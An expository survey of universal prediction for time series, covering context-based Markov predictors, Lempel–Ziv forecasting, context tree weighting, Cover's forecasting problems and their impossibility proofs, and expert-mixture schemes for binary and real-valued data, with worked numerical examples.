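The Laplace and Krichevsky–Trofimov rules treat a series as tosses of a single coin. To take the recent past into account, a forecaster can group the outcomes by the k outcomes immediately before them and apply either rule to each group separately. Boris Ryabko (2008), in *Applications of Universal Source Coding to Statistical Analysis of Time Series*, gives the example 00101100111010 with k = 2. In this series, 00 is followed by 1, 1; 01 by 0, 1, 1, 0; 10 by 1, 0, 1; and 11 by 0, 1, 0. The series ends in 10, so the next forecast uses the group 1, 0, 1, and the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule gives 1 a probability of 0.625.

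The difficulty is in choosing k. A short context can miss structure, while a long one has occurred only a few times. In a series of 10,000 binary outcomes, each of the 32 contexts of length 5 has occurred about 312 times on average, but each of the 1,024 contexts of length 10 has occurred only about 10 times. Adding up the regret bounds of the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule over all contexts puts a price on this, in bits:

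2ᵏ × (½ log₂(n/2ᵏ) + 1)

For 10,000 outcomes, the bound on the extra log loss from learning is about 8 bits for k = 0, 165 bits for k = 5 and 2,707 bits for k = 10. Increasing the context from five outcomes to ten is therefore guaranteed to reduce the total loss only if the extra context lowers the best possible log loss by at least about a quarter of a bit per outcome. After a million outcomes, a reduction of about 0.006 bits per outcome is enough. The best k depends on the process, which the forecaster does not know, and on the length of the series, which keeps growing.

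### Lengthening the context on a schedule

A simple remedy is to start with short contexts and lengthen them slowly. Feder and colleagues proved that this works even when the predictor is compared with all finite-state machines. In a machine with S states, the current state and the latest outcome determine the next state, and each state has its own guess. In hindsight, the best guess for a state is the outcome that followed it more often. The S-state predictability of a series is the smallest share of errors that any S-state machine can make on it. The finite-state predictability of an infinite series is the limit of this share as S grows. Despite its name, this limit is 0 for a perfectly predictable series and 1/2 for a totally unpredictable one.

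Running every machine and following the best would be hopeless, because there are S²ˢ ways to connect S states. That is 729 for three states and 10²⁰ for ten. Fortunately, Markov predictors are enough. On any binary series of any length, the share of errors made by the best predictor with contexts of length k is at most

√(ln S / (2(k + 1)))

higher than that of the best S-state machine.

The proof first supposes that a Markov forecaster is given the machine's state at the start of a block of k + 1 outcomes. The forecaster can then work out the machine's state at every step and predict at least as well as the machine. The initial state is one of S possibilities, so having it can reduce log loss by at most log₂ S bits over the block, or (log₂ S)/(k + 1) bits per outcome. Without it, the forecaster's log loss therefore exceeds the machine's by at most that amount. Converting bits into errors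 introduces the square root, as with Pinsker's inequality.

The bound is often very loose. Under it, k must be 103 to guarantee an error share within 0.1 of that of every eight-state machine. In Morvai and Weiss's odd-and-even process, a three-state machine can track whether the current run of 0s has even or odd length. With k = 10, the bound allows a Markov forecaster an excess log loss of 0.144 bits per outcome, but the actual excess is only 0.009 bits, because the last ten outcomes show whether the run is even or odd unless they are all 0s.

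*Universal Schemes for Sequential Decision from Individual Data Sequences* (Merhav and Feder, 1993) extended the result to other losses and to machines that randomize. The context length needed to come close to a given machine's performance does not depend on the series, so a forecaster can fix the schedule in advance.

Feder and colleagues divide the series into segments and use contexts of length k in the k-th segment. Each segment must be long enough that the average number of cases per context keeps rising. For example, the k-th segment could have 100k × 2ᵏ outcomes, so the lengths would be 200, 800, 2,400 and so on. Contexts of length 10 would then come into use after about 820,000 outcomes. In general, k can grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of outcomes. If k grew faster, there would soon be more possible contexts than outcomes, and most contexts would be new.

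In the long run, this predictor errs no more often than any finite-state machine, on any series. But the schedule does not depend on the data. If a series has an obvious pattern of length 10, the predictor still waits 820,000 outcomes before using it. If the series consists of coin tosses, the predictor keeps splitting its data into more groups, even though they are useless for prediction.

### Lempel–Ziv parsing

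The Lempel–Ziv algorithm of 1978, known as LZ78, lets repetitions in the series determine the context length. It cuts the series into phrases, each of which is the shortest string that is not already a phrase. Feder and colleagues use the example 00101010100, which becomes

0 | 01 | 010 | 1 | 0100

The phrases form a tree. At first, the tree has a root and two leaves, one for 0 and one for 1. Each phrase traces a path from the root to a leaf, which then splits into two new leaves. At any point in the tree, the forecast for 0 is the share of the leaves below that point that lie on the 0 branch, and likewise for 1. Before the fifth phrase, for example, the leaves are 00, 011, 0100, 0101, 10 and 11. Four of the six begin with 0, so the forecast for 0 at the root is 4/6. At the starts of the five phrases, the forecasts for 0 are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 4/6.

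Laplace's rule gives the same forecasts for the first outcomes of the phrases, which are 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. In effect, the algorithm uses the part of the current phrase seen so far as the context and applies Laplace's rule to the outcomes that followed this context in earlier phrases.

| Phrase | Probabilities given to its outcomes | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 2/3, 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 010 | 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 | 1/4 |
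| 1 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 0100 | 4/6, 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 | 1/6 |

Each probability is the number of leaves below the next point divided by the number below the current one. The intermediate counts cancel when multiplied along a path, so the product is 1 divided by the total number of leaves. The whole series has a probability of 1/720, a log loss of 9.5 bits for 11 outcomes. The total loss depends only on the number of phrases, and a repetitive series has few phrases because they quickly become long.

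To guess outcomes rather than give probabilities, Feder and colleagues randomize whenever a forecast is close to 1/2, as they do for constant guesses. They note that other researchers independently proposed the same algorithm for loading pages into a computer's fast memory before a program requests them.

The algorithm eventually does as well as a Markov predictor with any fixed context length k. Only the first k outcomes of each phrase have contexts shorter than k. Since all the phrases are different, a sequence of n outcomes contains at most on the order of n/log n phrases, so the share of outcomes with short contexts tends to zero. For the remaining outcomes, the algorithm uses at least as much context as the Markov predictor.

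When the length of the relevant past is unknown, the learning period is very long. The number of contexts can be almost as large as the number of outcomes, n, so each context has on average only about log₂ n past cases, or about 20 after a million outcomes. Feder and colleagues show that the excess share of errors shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(log n), compared with √(2ᵏ/n) for a predictor with a fixed context length k. Halving the fixed-length figure takes four times as many outcomes, while halving 1/√(log n) means raising n to the fourth power, for example from a million to 10²⁴.

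The Lempel–Ziv forecasts improve slowly even on the simplest data. For a million tosses of a fair coin, their expected log loss is about 0.019 bits per toss above the minimum, or 19,000 bits in total. On the same tosses, the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule without contexts loses at most 11 bits more than the minimum in total. With a million times as many tosses, the Lempel–Ziv forecasts still lose about 0.008 bits per toss more than the minimum.

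### Recent work on Lempel–Ziv forecasts

The method also works with rules other than Laplace's. Sagan and Weissman (2024), in *A Family of LZ78-based Universal Sequential Probability Assignments*, replace Laplace's rule with any mixture over the possible biases whose weights stay above some positive level. They prove that every such forecaster's log loss per outcome approaches the Lempel–Ziv code's length per outcome, at a rate that holds for all series at once. So none of these forecasters does worse in the long run than the best finite-state forecaster.

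The Lempel–Ziv forecasts can also do much better than any finite-state forecaster. Sagan and Weissman construct a series in which each phrase repeats the one before and adds a random bit, as in 0, 01, 011, 0110. The phrases are thus longer and longer beginnings of one string of coin tosses. To a forecaster with a fixed context length, the series eventually looks like coin tosses, because every context occurs at many places in the string, followed by different bits. The log loss of every finite-state forecaster therefore approaches 1 bit per outcome. The Lempel–Ziv forecasts match each phrase with earlier ones from its beginning, and their log loss tends to zero. After 1,000 phrases, or about 500,000 outcomes, the version with Laplace's rule has an average loss of 0.017 bits.

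Sagan and Weissman also tried the method as a classifier. They built one tree for each category and assigned each new item to the category whose tree had the lowest log loss on it. After about 14 seconds of training, the method correctly classified 98% of emails as spam or not spam, but only 75% of handwritten digits. They say that neural networks generally do better with the same amount of data, but use much more computation.

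Prediction with the tree is easier when there are many series from the same process. If all the series have the same length n, no context can be longer than n, so the number of cases for each possible context grows as series are added. *Information-computation trade-offs in non-linear transforms* (2025) proves that the redundancy of the forecasts over n outcomes tends to zero as the number of series grows.

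### Mixing over all orders

Instead of settling on one context length, a forecaster can use a mixture of all of them. Boris Ryabko's mixture gives a series x the probability

R(x) = w₀K₀(x) + w₁K₁(x) + w₂K₂(x) + ...

where K_k(x) is the probability that the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule gives the series when it uses contexts of length k. The weights begin 0.369, 0.131, 0.069 and decline slowly. After a single 0, for example, K₀ gives another 0 a probability of 3/4, while the longer contexts have no past cases and give 1/2. The mixture gives 0.59.

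The mixture bound implies that not knowing the Markov order adds at most −log₂ w bits to the total redundancy, where w is the weight of the true order. For order 10, this is 6.8 bits, whereas learning the 1,024 probabilities can add 2,707 bits over 10,000 outcomes. Boris Ryabko shows that, for every binary process of order k, the redundancy per outcome is at most about 2ᵏ log₂ n/(2n) after n outcomes. No forecaster can guarantee a smaller leading term, even if k is known. Researchers call the corresponding code twice-universal because it adapts to both the order and the probabilities.

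The drawback is computing time. Contexts longer than the series all give the same probability, so the sum has only finitely many different terms, but their number keeps growing, and so does the time needed for each outcome. In *Time-universal data compression and prediction*, Boris Ryabko (2018) avoids this by testing a few orders on an early part of the series and using only the best one for the whole series. The user sets the extra time allowed as a fraction of the time one order would take. With a million outcomes and 10% extra time, the method tests about four orders on roughly the first 25,000 outcomes. The number of orders tested grows without limit, though extremely slowly, as the series gets longer, so on a stationary process the average log loss still converges to the entropy rate.

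Choosing one order, unlike mixing, is risky because the early part of the series may differ from the rest, so the guarantee needs a stationary process or some similar stability. Choosing again before every outcome does not solve the problem. *Optimal Sequential Probability Assignment for Individual Sequences* (Weinberger, Merhav and Feder, 1994) shows that, for a wide class of selection rules, this approach fails to reach the best possible regret on some individual sequences, although it can work when a finite-state random process generates the data. The paper instead uses a mixture over machines of different sizes, whose regret against any of these machines is about ½ log₂ n bits per state for binary data, even if the forecaster does not know the right size.

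### Context tree weighting

Using a single context length for the whole series can force a predictor to learn more probabilities than it needs. Suppose the next outcome depends only on how many 0s have occurred since the last 1, with ten or more treated the same. Eleven contexts are then enough, namely the strings 1, 10, 100 and so on, up to a 1 followed by nine 0s, plus a run of ten 0s. A predictor with a fixed context length of 10 has to learn separate probabilities for 1,024 contexts.

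*The Context-Tree Weighting Method* (Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens, 1995) mixes over all the ways of choosing such contexts up to a maximum length D. Each choice corresponds to a tree, and there are 5 trees for D = 2, 677 for D = 4 and about 2¹⁵⁰ for D = 8. Earlier mixtures of this kind needed complicated updates. Other methods estimated the relevant context at each step, using constants that made no difference in the limit but could matter a great deal for series of realistic length.

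Context tree weighting handles all the trees at once with a simple recursion. For every context s of length at most D, it keeps the numbers of 0s and 1s that have followed s. From these counts, it computes P_e(s), the probability that the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule gives to the outcomes that followed s. It then computes a weighted probability P_w(s). If s has the maximum length D, P_w(s) is equal to P_e(s). Otherwise,

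P_w(s) = ½ P_e(s) + ½ P_w(0s) P_w(1s)

where 0s and 1s are the contexts obtained by looking one outcome further back. The first term treats everything that followed s as one group, and the second splits it in two. The value for the empty context, at the root of the tree, is the mixture's probability for the whole series.

As an example with D = 2, take the repeating pattern 0, 0, 1. Suppose the outcomes 0, 1 came first and the forecaster has since seen 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. The table gives the values after these eight outcomes and after a ninth outcome of 1.

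| Context | 0s and 1s that followed | P_e | P_w | P_w if the ninth outcome is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 and 2 | 0.3750 | 0.3750 | 0.3125 |
| 10 | 3 and 0 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |
| 01 | 3 and 0 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |
| 11 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 3 and 2 | 0.0117 | 0.0645 | 0.0513 |
| 1 | 3 and 0 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |
| Empty | 6 and 2 | 0.0030 | 0.0116 | 0.0084 |

For the context 0, the calculation is ½ × 0.0117 + ½ × 0.3750 × 0.3125 = 0.0645. For the empty context, it is ½ × 0.0030 + ½ × 0.0645 × 0.3125 = 0.0116.

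The forecast probability that the ninth outcome is 1 is the new root value divided by the old one, which is 0.73. Without contexts, the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule would give only 0.28, because 1s are rare in the series as a whole. After eight outcomes, 79% of the mixture's weight is on the two trees that distinguish 00 from 10.

The update changed only the values for 00, 0 and the empty context, the contexts that matched the latest outcomes. In general, each outcome requires D + 1 updates, regardless of the number of trees.

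The regret bound has two parts. One is the cost of not knowing the tree. Describing a tree takes one yes-or-no answer for each context shorter than D, saying whether to look further back, and each answer costs one bit. In the example, the tree with contexts 1, 10 and 00 takes three answers and has a starting weight of 1/8, while the tree with no context at all takes one answer and has a weight of 1/2. *Context Tree Switching* (2011) describes this weighting as an Ockham-like penalty on large trees. The other part is the cost of learning the probabilities. For a tree with m contexts, it is at most

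m × (½ log₂(n/m) + 1)

provided that n is at least m.

For the process that counts 0s up to ten, with D = 10 and 10,000 outcomes, the bound for context tree weighting is 84 bits, made up of 19 for the tree and 65 for the probabilities. The bound for a fixed context length of 10 is 2,707 bits. The bound for context tree weighting holds for every individual series, at every length.

The user has to choose D, but setting it too high does little harm to the forecasts, because describing a tree with m contexts adds at most 2m − 1 bits to the code length, whatever D is. A large D mainly requires more computation. Willems and colleagues also report a version with no limit on D, whose memory use grows only in proportion to the length of the series. Its average code length reaches the entropy rate on every stationary ergodic process.

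### Memory, computation and speed

The table compares the methods on binary data. The last column gives the approximate excess log loss per outcome, without the smaller terms.

| Method | Contexts stored after n outcomes | Contexts updated per outcome | Excess log loss per outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled context length | 2ᵏ for the current length k | 1 | Depends on the schedule |
| Lempel–Ziv | At most of the order of n/log n | 1 | At most of the order of (log log n)/log n |
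| Mixture over all orders | Keeps growing with the orders in use | Grows with n | 2ᵏ log₂ n/(2n) for order k |
| Context tree weighting | At most n(D + 1) | D + 1 | m log₂ n/(2n) for m contexts |

Context tree weighting is usually the best compromise when a moderate number of contexts describes the process. The leading term of its excess loss matches the lower bound, which is half the logarithm of the series length for each unknown probability. Weinberger and colleagues prove a similar bound for finite-state machines, showing that no forecaster can do noticeably better on most series, in a sense they define. They note that Lempel–Ziv forecasts fall well short of this standard because their contexts keep growing even when short ones would be enough.

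Lempel–Ziv forecasts can outperform finite-state forecasters when the relevant past has no limit. In *The LZ78 Source*, Sagan, Dembo and colleagues (2025) study random series produced by growing a Lempel–Ziv tree and giving each point in it a coin with a randomly chosen bias. If the biases follow Jeffreys' prior, the lowest possible average log loss is 0.56 bits per outcome, and Lempel–Ziv forecasts that use the same prior achieve it. The best finite-state forecaster approaches 1 bit, no better than always answering 1/2. Any fixed maximum context length therefore fails in the long run, although a larger maximum delays the failure.

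On short series the ranking is less clear. Sagan and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of neural network used in large language models, on 100,000 such series of 2,048 outcomes each. On new series from the same source, transformers with three to five layers had a lower log loss than context tree weighting at every depth tested. They did about as well as the best predictor in hindsight with contexts of length 7, but their loss was still far above the lowest possible. Without further training, the same transformers did about as well on human DNA as context tree weighting with depths of 3 to 5.

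## Can one scheme work for every stationary process?

Several methods that adapt their context length reach the entropy rate in average log loss on every stationary ergodic process, but this does not settle whether their individual forecasts ever become reliable. Thomas Cover raised this question in 1975. A long enough series from an ergodic process reveals the probability of every finite string, so a forecaster can eventually learn everything about the process, but Cover wanted to know whether it can learn fast enough to make its forecasts reliable.

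He posed the question in two forms. In the backward problem, the forecaster estimates the probability of one fixed outcome, such as rain tomorrow, from more and more of the past, first ten days, then a hundred, and so on. Is there a rule whose estimates converge to the probability of rain given the entire past? In the forward problem, the forecaster starts recording on some day and issues a new forecast every day. Is there a rule whose forecasts approach and stay close to the true probabilities given the days recorded so far? In both problems, a single rule must succeed with probability 1 on every stationary ergodic binary process.

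The problems look almost the same, but the answer is yes for the backward problem and no for the forward one.

### A fixed outcome and a growing past

Donald Ornstein published a rule that solves the backward problem in 1978, and Paul Algoet extended it in 1992 to outcomes from much more general sets, including the real numbers. Both constructions are complicated. Morvai, Yakowitz and Györfi (1996), in *Nonparametric inference for ergodic, stationary time series*, found a much simpler rule, which averages a few carefully chosen past cases:

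1. Take the latest outcome as the pattern. Find its most recent earlier occurrence and note the outcome that followed.
2. Extend the pattern back to the start of that earlier occurrence. Find the most recent earlier occurrence of the longer pattern and again note what followed.
3. Repeat until the record runs out. The estimated probability of a 1 is the share of 1s among the noted outcomes.

Suppose the record is 10110100101101. The latest outcome is 1, and a 0 followed the previous 1. The pattern becomes 101, and a 1 followed the previous 101. The pattern becomes 101101, which also occurs at the start of the record, followed by a 0. The estimate is the average of 0, 1 and 0, which is 1/3.

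The proof uses stationarity, which implies that, given the current pattern, the outcome that followed its previous occurrence was as likely to be 1 as the next outcome is. As the pattern grows, this probability approaches the probability given the entire past. The noted outcomes differ from these probabilities, but the differences behave like winnings in a series of fair bets, so their average tends to zero.

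The rule needs an enormous amount of data. In the example, 14 outcomes provide three cases, and a fourth case requires the whole string of 14 to occur again. If the outcomes are fair coin tosses, this takes 2¹⁴, or 16,384, outcomes on average. If it takes that long, the next pattern has more than 16,000 outcomes, and the average number of outcomes before it recurs has over 4,900 digits. Morvai, Yakowitz and Algoet (1997), in *Weakly Convergent Nonparametric Forecasting of Stationary Time Series*, report that for every ergodic process with a positive entropy rate, the record needed for k cases eventually exceeds a tower of exponentials whose height grows with k. They knew of no application of such rules to real or simulated data.

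### Why the forward problem is harder

A forecaster can use a backward rule in the forward problem by treating each day's next outcome as the fixed one. Because the process is stationary, the error after n days has the same distribution as the backward error with n days of past data, so the chance of an error above any given size tends to zero.

This does not rule out errors that recur forever. Suppose a large error occurs on day n with probability 1/n, independently of other days. That probability falls towards zero, but the expected number of large errors is about 14 in the first million days and 21 in the first billion, and it grows without limit. Large errors then recur forever with probability 1. The backward problem avoids such recurring errors because every estimate is of the same outcome and each new one uses more of the same past, whereas the forward problem has a new outcome and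 a new context every day.

A forecaster needs much less data if large errors only have to become unlikely. The 1997 rule of Morvai and colleagues takes the last k outcomes as the context, finds a set number of its most recent earlier occurrences, and averages the outcomes that followed them. After a million outcomes, one suitable choice is a context of nine outcomes and a thousand occurrences. It is not known whether the rule also solves the backward problem with probability 1.

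### A process built to defeat a forecaster

David Bailey proved in his 1976 doctoral thesis that no rule solves the forward problem, and Boris Ryabko gave a simpler proof in 1988. Bailey never published his proof, and Ryabko published only a sketch of his. Györfi, Morvai and Yakowitz therefore simplified Ryabko's construction and published a full proof in *Limits to consistent on-line forecasting for ergodic time series* (1998).

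The proof takes any forecasting rule and constructs a process on which it fails. A chain moves through the states 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. From 0 it always moves to 1, and from 1 it always moves to 2. From 2 and every higher state, it moves either up by one or back to 0, with equal probability. In the long run it spends a quarter of its time in each of states 0 and 1, and a share of 1/2ʲ in each state j from 2 upwards.

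The forecaster sees only a label for each state, which makes the process a hidden Markov chain. States 0 and 1 have the label 0, and the even states from 2 upwards have the label 1. The designer, who knows the forecasting rule, chooses the labels of the odd states from 3 upwards one at a time.

The forecaster can still work out which state the chain is in, because the string 0, 0, 1 appears only when the chain passes through states 0, 1 and 2, and the forecaster can count steps from there. But no forecaster can learn a state's label before the chain has visited that state.

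Suppose the chain starts in state 0 and has just reached state 6 for the first time. With probability 1/2 it returns to state 0, and the next outcome is 0. Otherwise it moves to state 7, and the next outcome is the label of state 7. The true probability of a 1 is therefore 1/2 if that label is 1, and zero if the label is 0. The chain has visited only states 0 to 6, so the past outcomes contain no information about which of these two probabilities is correct.

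The designer now works out the rule's forecast at this moment for every possible series that starts in state 0. These series have a total probability of 1/4. The forecast probability of a 1 is at least 1/4 for some of them and less than 1/4 for the others, so one of the two groups must have a probability of at least 1/8. If the group with the high forecasts is more probable, the designer labels state 7 with a 0, which makes the true probability of a 1 zero. Otherwise, the designer labels it with a 1, which makes the true probability 1/2. In either case, the forecast is wrong by at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/8.

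The designer does the same for states 9, 11 and so on. Later labels cannot change earlier forecasts, so the choices never conflict. Beyond any point in the chain, the chance of at least one such error is at least 1/8, so errors of at least 1/4 recur forever with probability at least 1/8.

Boris Ryabko states a stronger form in *Compression-based methods for nonparametric density estimation, on-line prediction, regression and classification*, in which errors above some fixed size recur with probability 1. His original process had three outcomes, a, b and c. A return to state 0 produced an a. A move up produced a b with probability 1/3 and a c with probability 2/3, or the reverse, depending on the state. After seeing the outcome of a first visit to a state, the forecaster therefore still did not know for certain whether b or c was more likely there.

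The process depends on the rule. Someone who knew the labels would forecast this process well, and a different rule might also handle it, but that rule would fail on some other process. In *Guessing the Output of a Stationary Binary Time Series*, Morvai (2003) states the result in terms of weather: no forecaster can be sure of eventually giving nearly correct chances of rain every day in every stationary climate. He also shows that a forecaster who may choose when to forecast can avoid the problem.

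The argument also works without a long memory. If outcomes can take infinitely many values, each state can have its own number, which gives the process Markov order 1. For this case, Györfi and colleagues show that errors of at least 1/8 in estimating the expected next value occur infinitely often, again with probability at least 1/8.

### Accuracy on average

Errors can recur forever and still be too rare to affect the average. In the designed process, a chain that starts in state 0 takes 4ᵏ − 2 steps on average to first reach state 2k. For state 20 that is about a million steps, and by then the forecaster has met only ten unknown labels. Ten errors of 1/4 in a million forecasts add 0.0000025 to the average error.

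Bailey showed that if a forecaster takes any rule that solves the backward problem and uses it forwards, the average forecast error tends to zero with probability 1 on every stationary ergodic process. His argument relies on an extension of the ergodic theorem usually credited to Leo Breiman.

Universal codes give a similar guarantee and need far less data than Ornstein's rule. A universal code is a compression method whose number of bits per outcome tends to the entropy rate on every stationary ergodic process. Boris Ryabko proved that his mixture over all Markov orders has this property and that any universal code leads to accurate forecasts on average. The argument has four steps.

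1. Give every string a probability proportional to 2⁻ˡ, where l is the length of its code word. This turns the code into a forecaster whose log loss per outcome tends to the entropy rate.
2. By the Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem, the log loss per outcome of a forecaster who knows the process also tends to the entropy rate. The difference between the two therefore tends to zero.
3. The expected total difference is the sum of the expected excess losses at the individual steps. None of these is negative, so they cannot cancel, and their average must tend to zero.
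4. By Pinsker's inequality, a small average excess loss implies a small average error in the probabilities.

For example, if a code for binary data uses 0.01 bits per outcome more than the minimum, the forecast probability of a 1 is wrong by at most 0.059 on average.

The Lempel–Ziv forecasts can be good on average even though their errors never stop. On a series of only 0s, the phrases are 0, 00, 000 and so on. The version with Laplace's rule gives the last 0 of every phrase a probability of 1/2, because each phrase ends at a point in the tree where no earlier phrase has continued. This happens about 1,400 times in the first million outcomes, although the true probability is always 1. The average log loss is still only 0.013 bits per outcome, and it tends to zero. In their 1997 paper, Morvai and colleagues note that the forecasts also deteriorate for stationary processes in general whenever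 a phrase is about to end, because they then rest on very few cases.

Another option is to require accuracy at every step, but only for some processes. Morvai and Weiss describe a rule that is accurate on average for every stationary ergodic process and accurate at every step, from some point on, if the process is continuous. Continuity means that outcomes far enough in the past have almost no effect on the probability of the next outcome, whatever the more recent outcomes are. Every process of finite Markov order is continuous, but the odd-and-even process is not, because after a long run of 0s the position of a distant 1 determines whether another 1 is possible.

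Their rule uses the longest context that has occurred at least √n times in n outcomes, up to a maximum length of one-tenth of log₂ n. The maximum reaches two outcomes only after about a million outcomes (2²⁰), and ten only after about 10³⁰ (2¹⁰⁰). A forecaster who followed this schedule would ignore most of the structure in any real series.

### The lowest possible error rate

Algoet proved in 1994 that every stationary ergodic process has a minimum error rate for guesses, L*. With probability 1, any guesser's long-run share of errors is at least L*, and a single rule achieves L* on every such process. To define L*, let p be the probability that the next outcome is a 1, given the entire past. Even a guesser who knows p errs with probability at least min(p, 1 − p), the smaller of the two probabilities, and L* is the average of this minimum over all possible pasts. In the odd-and-even process,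 40% of the outcomes are effectively coin tosses and the rest are certain, so L* is 20%.

Accurate probabilities lead to this minimum. If a forecaster always guesses the outcome to which it gives the higher probability, its chance of error exceeds the lowest possible chance by at most twice the error in its probability of a 1. So if the average error in the probabilities tends to zero along the series, the share of wrong guesses tends to L*.

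Dębowski and Steifer (2020), in *Universal Coding and Prediction on Ergodic Martin-Löf Random Points*, point out that Ryabko's theorem for universal codes does not prove that every universal code provides an optimal guesser. The theorem concerns the expected value of the average error, taken over all series that the process might produce. This expected value can tend to zero even if the average error along a single series keeps fluctuating.

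Dębowski and Steifer close the gap for codes that never give the next outcome too small a probability. The log loss on the outcome at step n must be small compared with √(n/ln n), which is about 269 bits at a million outcomes. The mixture over all Markov orders easily meets this condition. After a million outcomes, neither the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule nor a mixture of such rules gives any outcome a probability below about one in two million, so the log loss at that step is at most 21 bits. Dębowski and Steifer leave open whether the condition is necessary.

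### Combining all the Markov orders

The optimal guessers based on Ornstein's theorem need too much data to be practical. Györfi and colleagues (1999) reach L* with much simpler components. Their algorithm uses exponential weights to combine one expert for each Markov order.

1. Expert k finds all earlier occurrences of the last k outcomes and guesses whichever outcome followed them more often. If there is a tie, or if there are no earlier cases, it guesses 1.
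2. When the number of the current outcome reaches a power of two, N, the algorithm gives experts 1 to 2N a weight of 1 each. It sets the learning rate η to √(8 ln(2N)/N).
3. Until the next power of two, it guesses and updates the weights by the usual rule for exponential weights. It then restarts with twice as many experts, equal weights and a lower learning rate.

From outcome 8,192 to outcome 16,383, for example, the algorithm uses 16,384 experts, and each mistake lowers an expert's weight by about 9%. The restart erases the weights but not the data, so the experts still use the whole series. Adding more experts would make no difference, because their contexts would be longer than the series and have no earlier cases, so they would all guess 1.

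The bound for exponential weights limits the extra mistakes between two restarts to √(N ln(2N)/2) on average. For the stretch that begins at outcome 8,192, this is about 199. Adding up the limits for all stretches up to outcome 10,000 gives 612. Györfi and colleagues simplify the sum to a slightly looser formula, which holds for every individual series. After n outcomes, the algorithm's expected share of errors exceeds that of the best expert by at most

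2.01 × √((log₂ n + 1)/n)

| Outcomes | Limit on the extra share of errors (percentage points) | Limit on extra mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.6 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 21.0 | 210 |
| 10,000 | 7.6 | 760 |
| 100,000 | 2.7 | 2,667 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9 | 9,196 |

For 100 outcomes the bound is useless, because it is no better than the 50% error rate of tossing a coin. For 10,000 outcomes, if the best order errs 20% of the time, the algorithm errs at most 27.6% of the time on average. The bound does not depend on whether the best order is 1 or 50.

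The bound alone does not show that the algorithm reaches L*, because the best expert might do badly. The rest of the proof assumes that the process is stationary and ergodic. Every context of length k that the process can produce therefore keeps recurring, and expert k eventually learns which outcome is more likely after each one. Expert k can then do worse than a guesser who knows the entire past only if the last k outcomes favor a different guess or leave the two outcomes equally likely. The probability of this tends to zero as k grows, because the probability of a 1 given the last k outcomes approaches the probability given the entire past.

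For any margin, however small, some expert's long-run error rate is therefore within that margin of L*. The algorithm does as well as this expert in the long run. Since this holds for every margin, the algorithm's long-run error rate is at most L*, and by Algoet's theorem it cannot be lower.

The rate in the table applies only to the comparison with the best order. How quickly the best order's share of errors approaches L* depends on the process. If the process has a finite Markov order m, expert m needs time to learn what follows each of the 2ᵐ contexts. For a version of the algorithm whose experts use Laplace's rule, Györfi and colleagues show that this learning adds at most about a constant times √(2ᵐ log n/n) to the expected share of errors. When no finite order is enough, the proof gives no rate.

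### Processes that are not stationary

Few people who apply these methods to share prices or written text believe that the process is stationary, but they hope that some stationary process describes the data well enough for forecasting. Ryabko and Ryabko (2015), in *Predicting the outcomes of every process for which an asymptotically accurate stationary ...*, make this precise by asking whether one predictor can succeed on every process, stationary or not, for which the forecasts of some stationary ergodic process have an average excess log loss that tends to zero. Daniil Ryabko had left this question open in his earlier paper on the realizable and nonrealizable cases.

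The answer is no, because the class includes every fixed series of 0s and 1s. The proof again uses a hidden Markov chain, with states 1, 2, 3, .... For any series x₁, x₂, x₃, ..., state j has the label xⱼ. The chain moves from state j to state j + 1 with probability j²/(j + 1)² and otherwise returns to state 1.

The chain returns to state 1 often enough to have a stationary version, which spends about 61% of its time in state 1. The chain becomes less likely to turn back as it climbs, moving from state 10 to state 11 with probability 0.83 and from state 100 to state 101 with probability 0.98. The probability of starting in state 1 and climbing through the first n states without a return is 0.61/n². The process therefore assigns at least this probability to the first n outcomes of the series, so its total log loss on them is at most 0.72 + 2 log₂ n bits. For a million outcomes this is less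 than 41 bits, however irregular the series is.

Every fixed series thus has a stationary predictor that forecasts it almost perfectly, but only because the labels contain the whole series. No single predictor can succeed on the entire class, because it would have to succeed on every fixed series, and every predictor loses at least 1 bit per outcome on some series. The same argument applies to squared error and other common losses, and to accuracy at every step instead of on average.

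The infinite number of states is essential. Ryabko and Ryabko report that if the stationary predictors are limited to hidden Markov chains with any finite number of states, one predictor succeeds on every process that at least one of these chains learns to predict.

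## How are series of real numbers predicted?

The methods described so far rely on contexts that repeat, but a window of several real numbers, such as temperatures or prices, almost never repeats exactly. Rounding helps only a little. A thermometer that reads to a tenth of a degree over a range of 30 degrees has 300 possible readings, so there are about 2.4 trillion different windows of five readings, compared with 32 for a binary series.

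Series of real numbers can be predicted using past windows that are similar, rather than identical, to the current one. The usual loss is squared error, for which the best forecast is the expected value of the next outcome given the past. As with guesses, Algoet proved that there is a lowest achievable long-run loss, L*, which here is the mean squared error of a forecaster who knows the process and its entire past.

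### Experts with a window and a resolution

László Györfi and Gábor Lugosi introduced a simple way to reach L* on bounded series in 2001, and Györfi and György Ottucsák extended it to unbounded series in 2007. *Nonparametric sequential prediction of time series* (Biau, Bleakley and colleagues, 2008) describes both versions and adds more flexible ones.

Each expert has a window length k and a resolution, which determines how similar two windows must be to match. It searches the record for windows that match the last k outcomes and forecasts the average of the outcomes that followed those windows. If it finds no match, it forecasts zero.

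In the original version, the experts divide the number line into cells and treat two windows as similar if their corresponding outcomes lie in the same cells. This can separate close values. With a boundary at 20 degrees, 19.9 and 20.1 are in different cells, while 20.1 and 24.9 may share one. Kernel experts instead accept every window within a fixed distance of the current one, and some versions give closer windows more weight. The user still has to choose distances that suit the scale of the data. Nearest-neighbor experts avoid this by using the closest windows, with their number set as a fixed share of all past windows. An expert with a share of 1% averages over about 10 cases after 1,000 outcomes and 100 after 10,000.

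A mixture then combines the experts by exponential weights. If an expert has a starting weight q and a total squared error S so far, its weight in the forecast of outcome n is proportional to q × e^(−S/√n).

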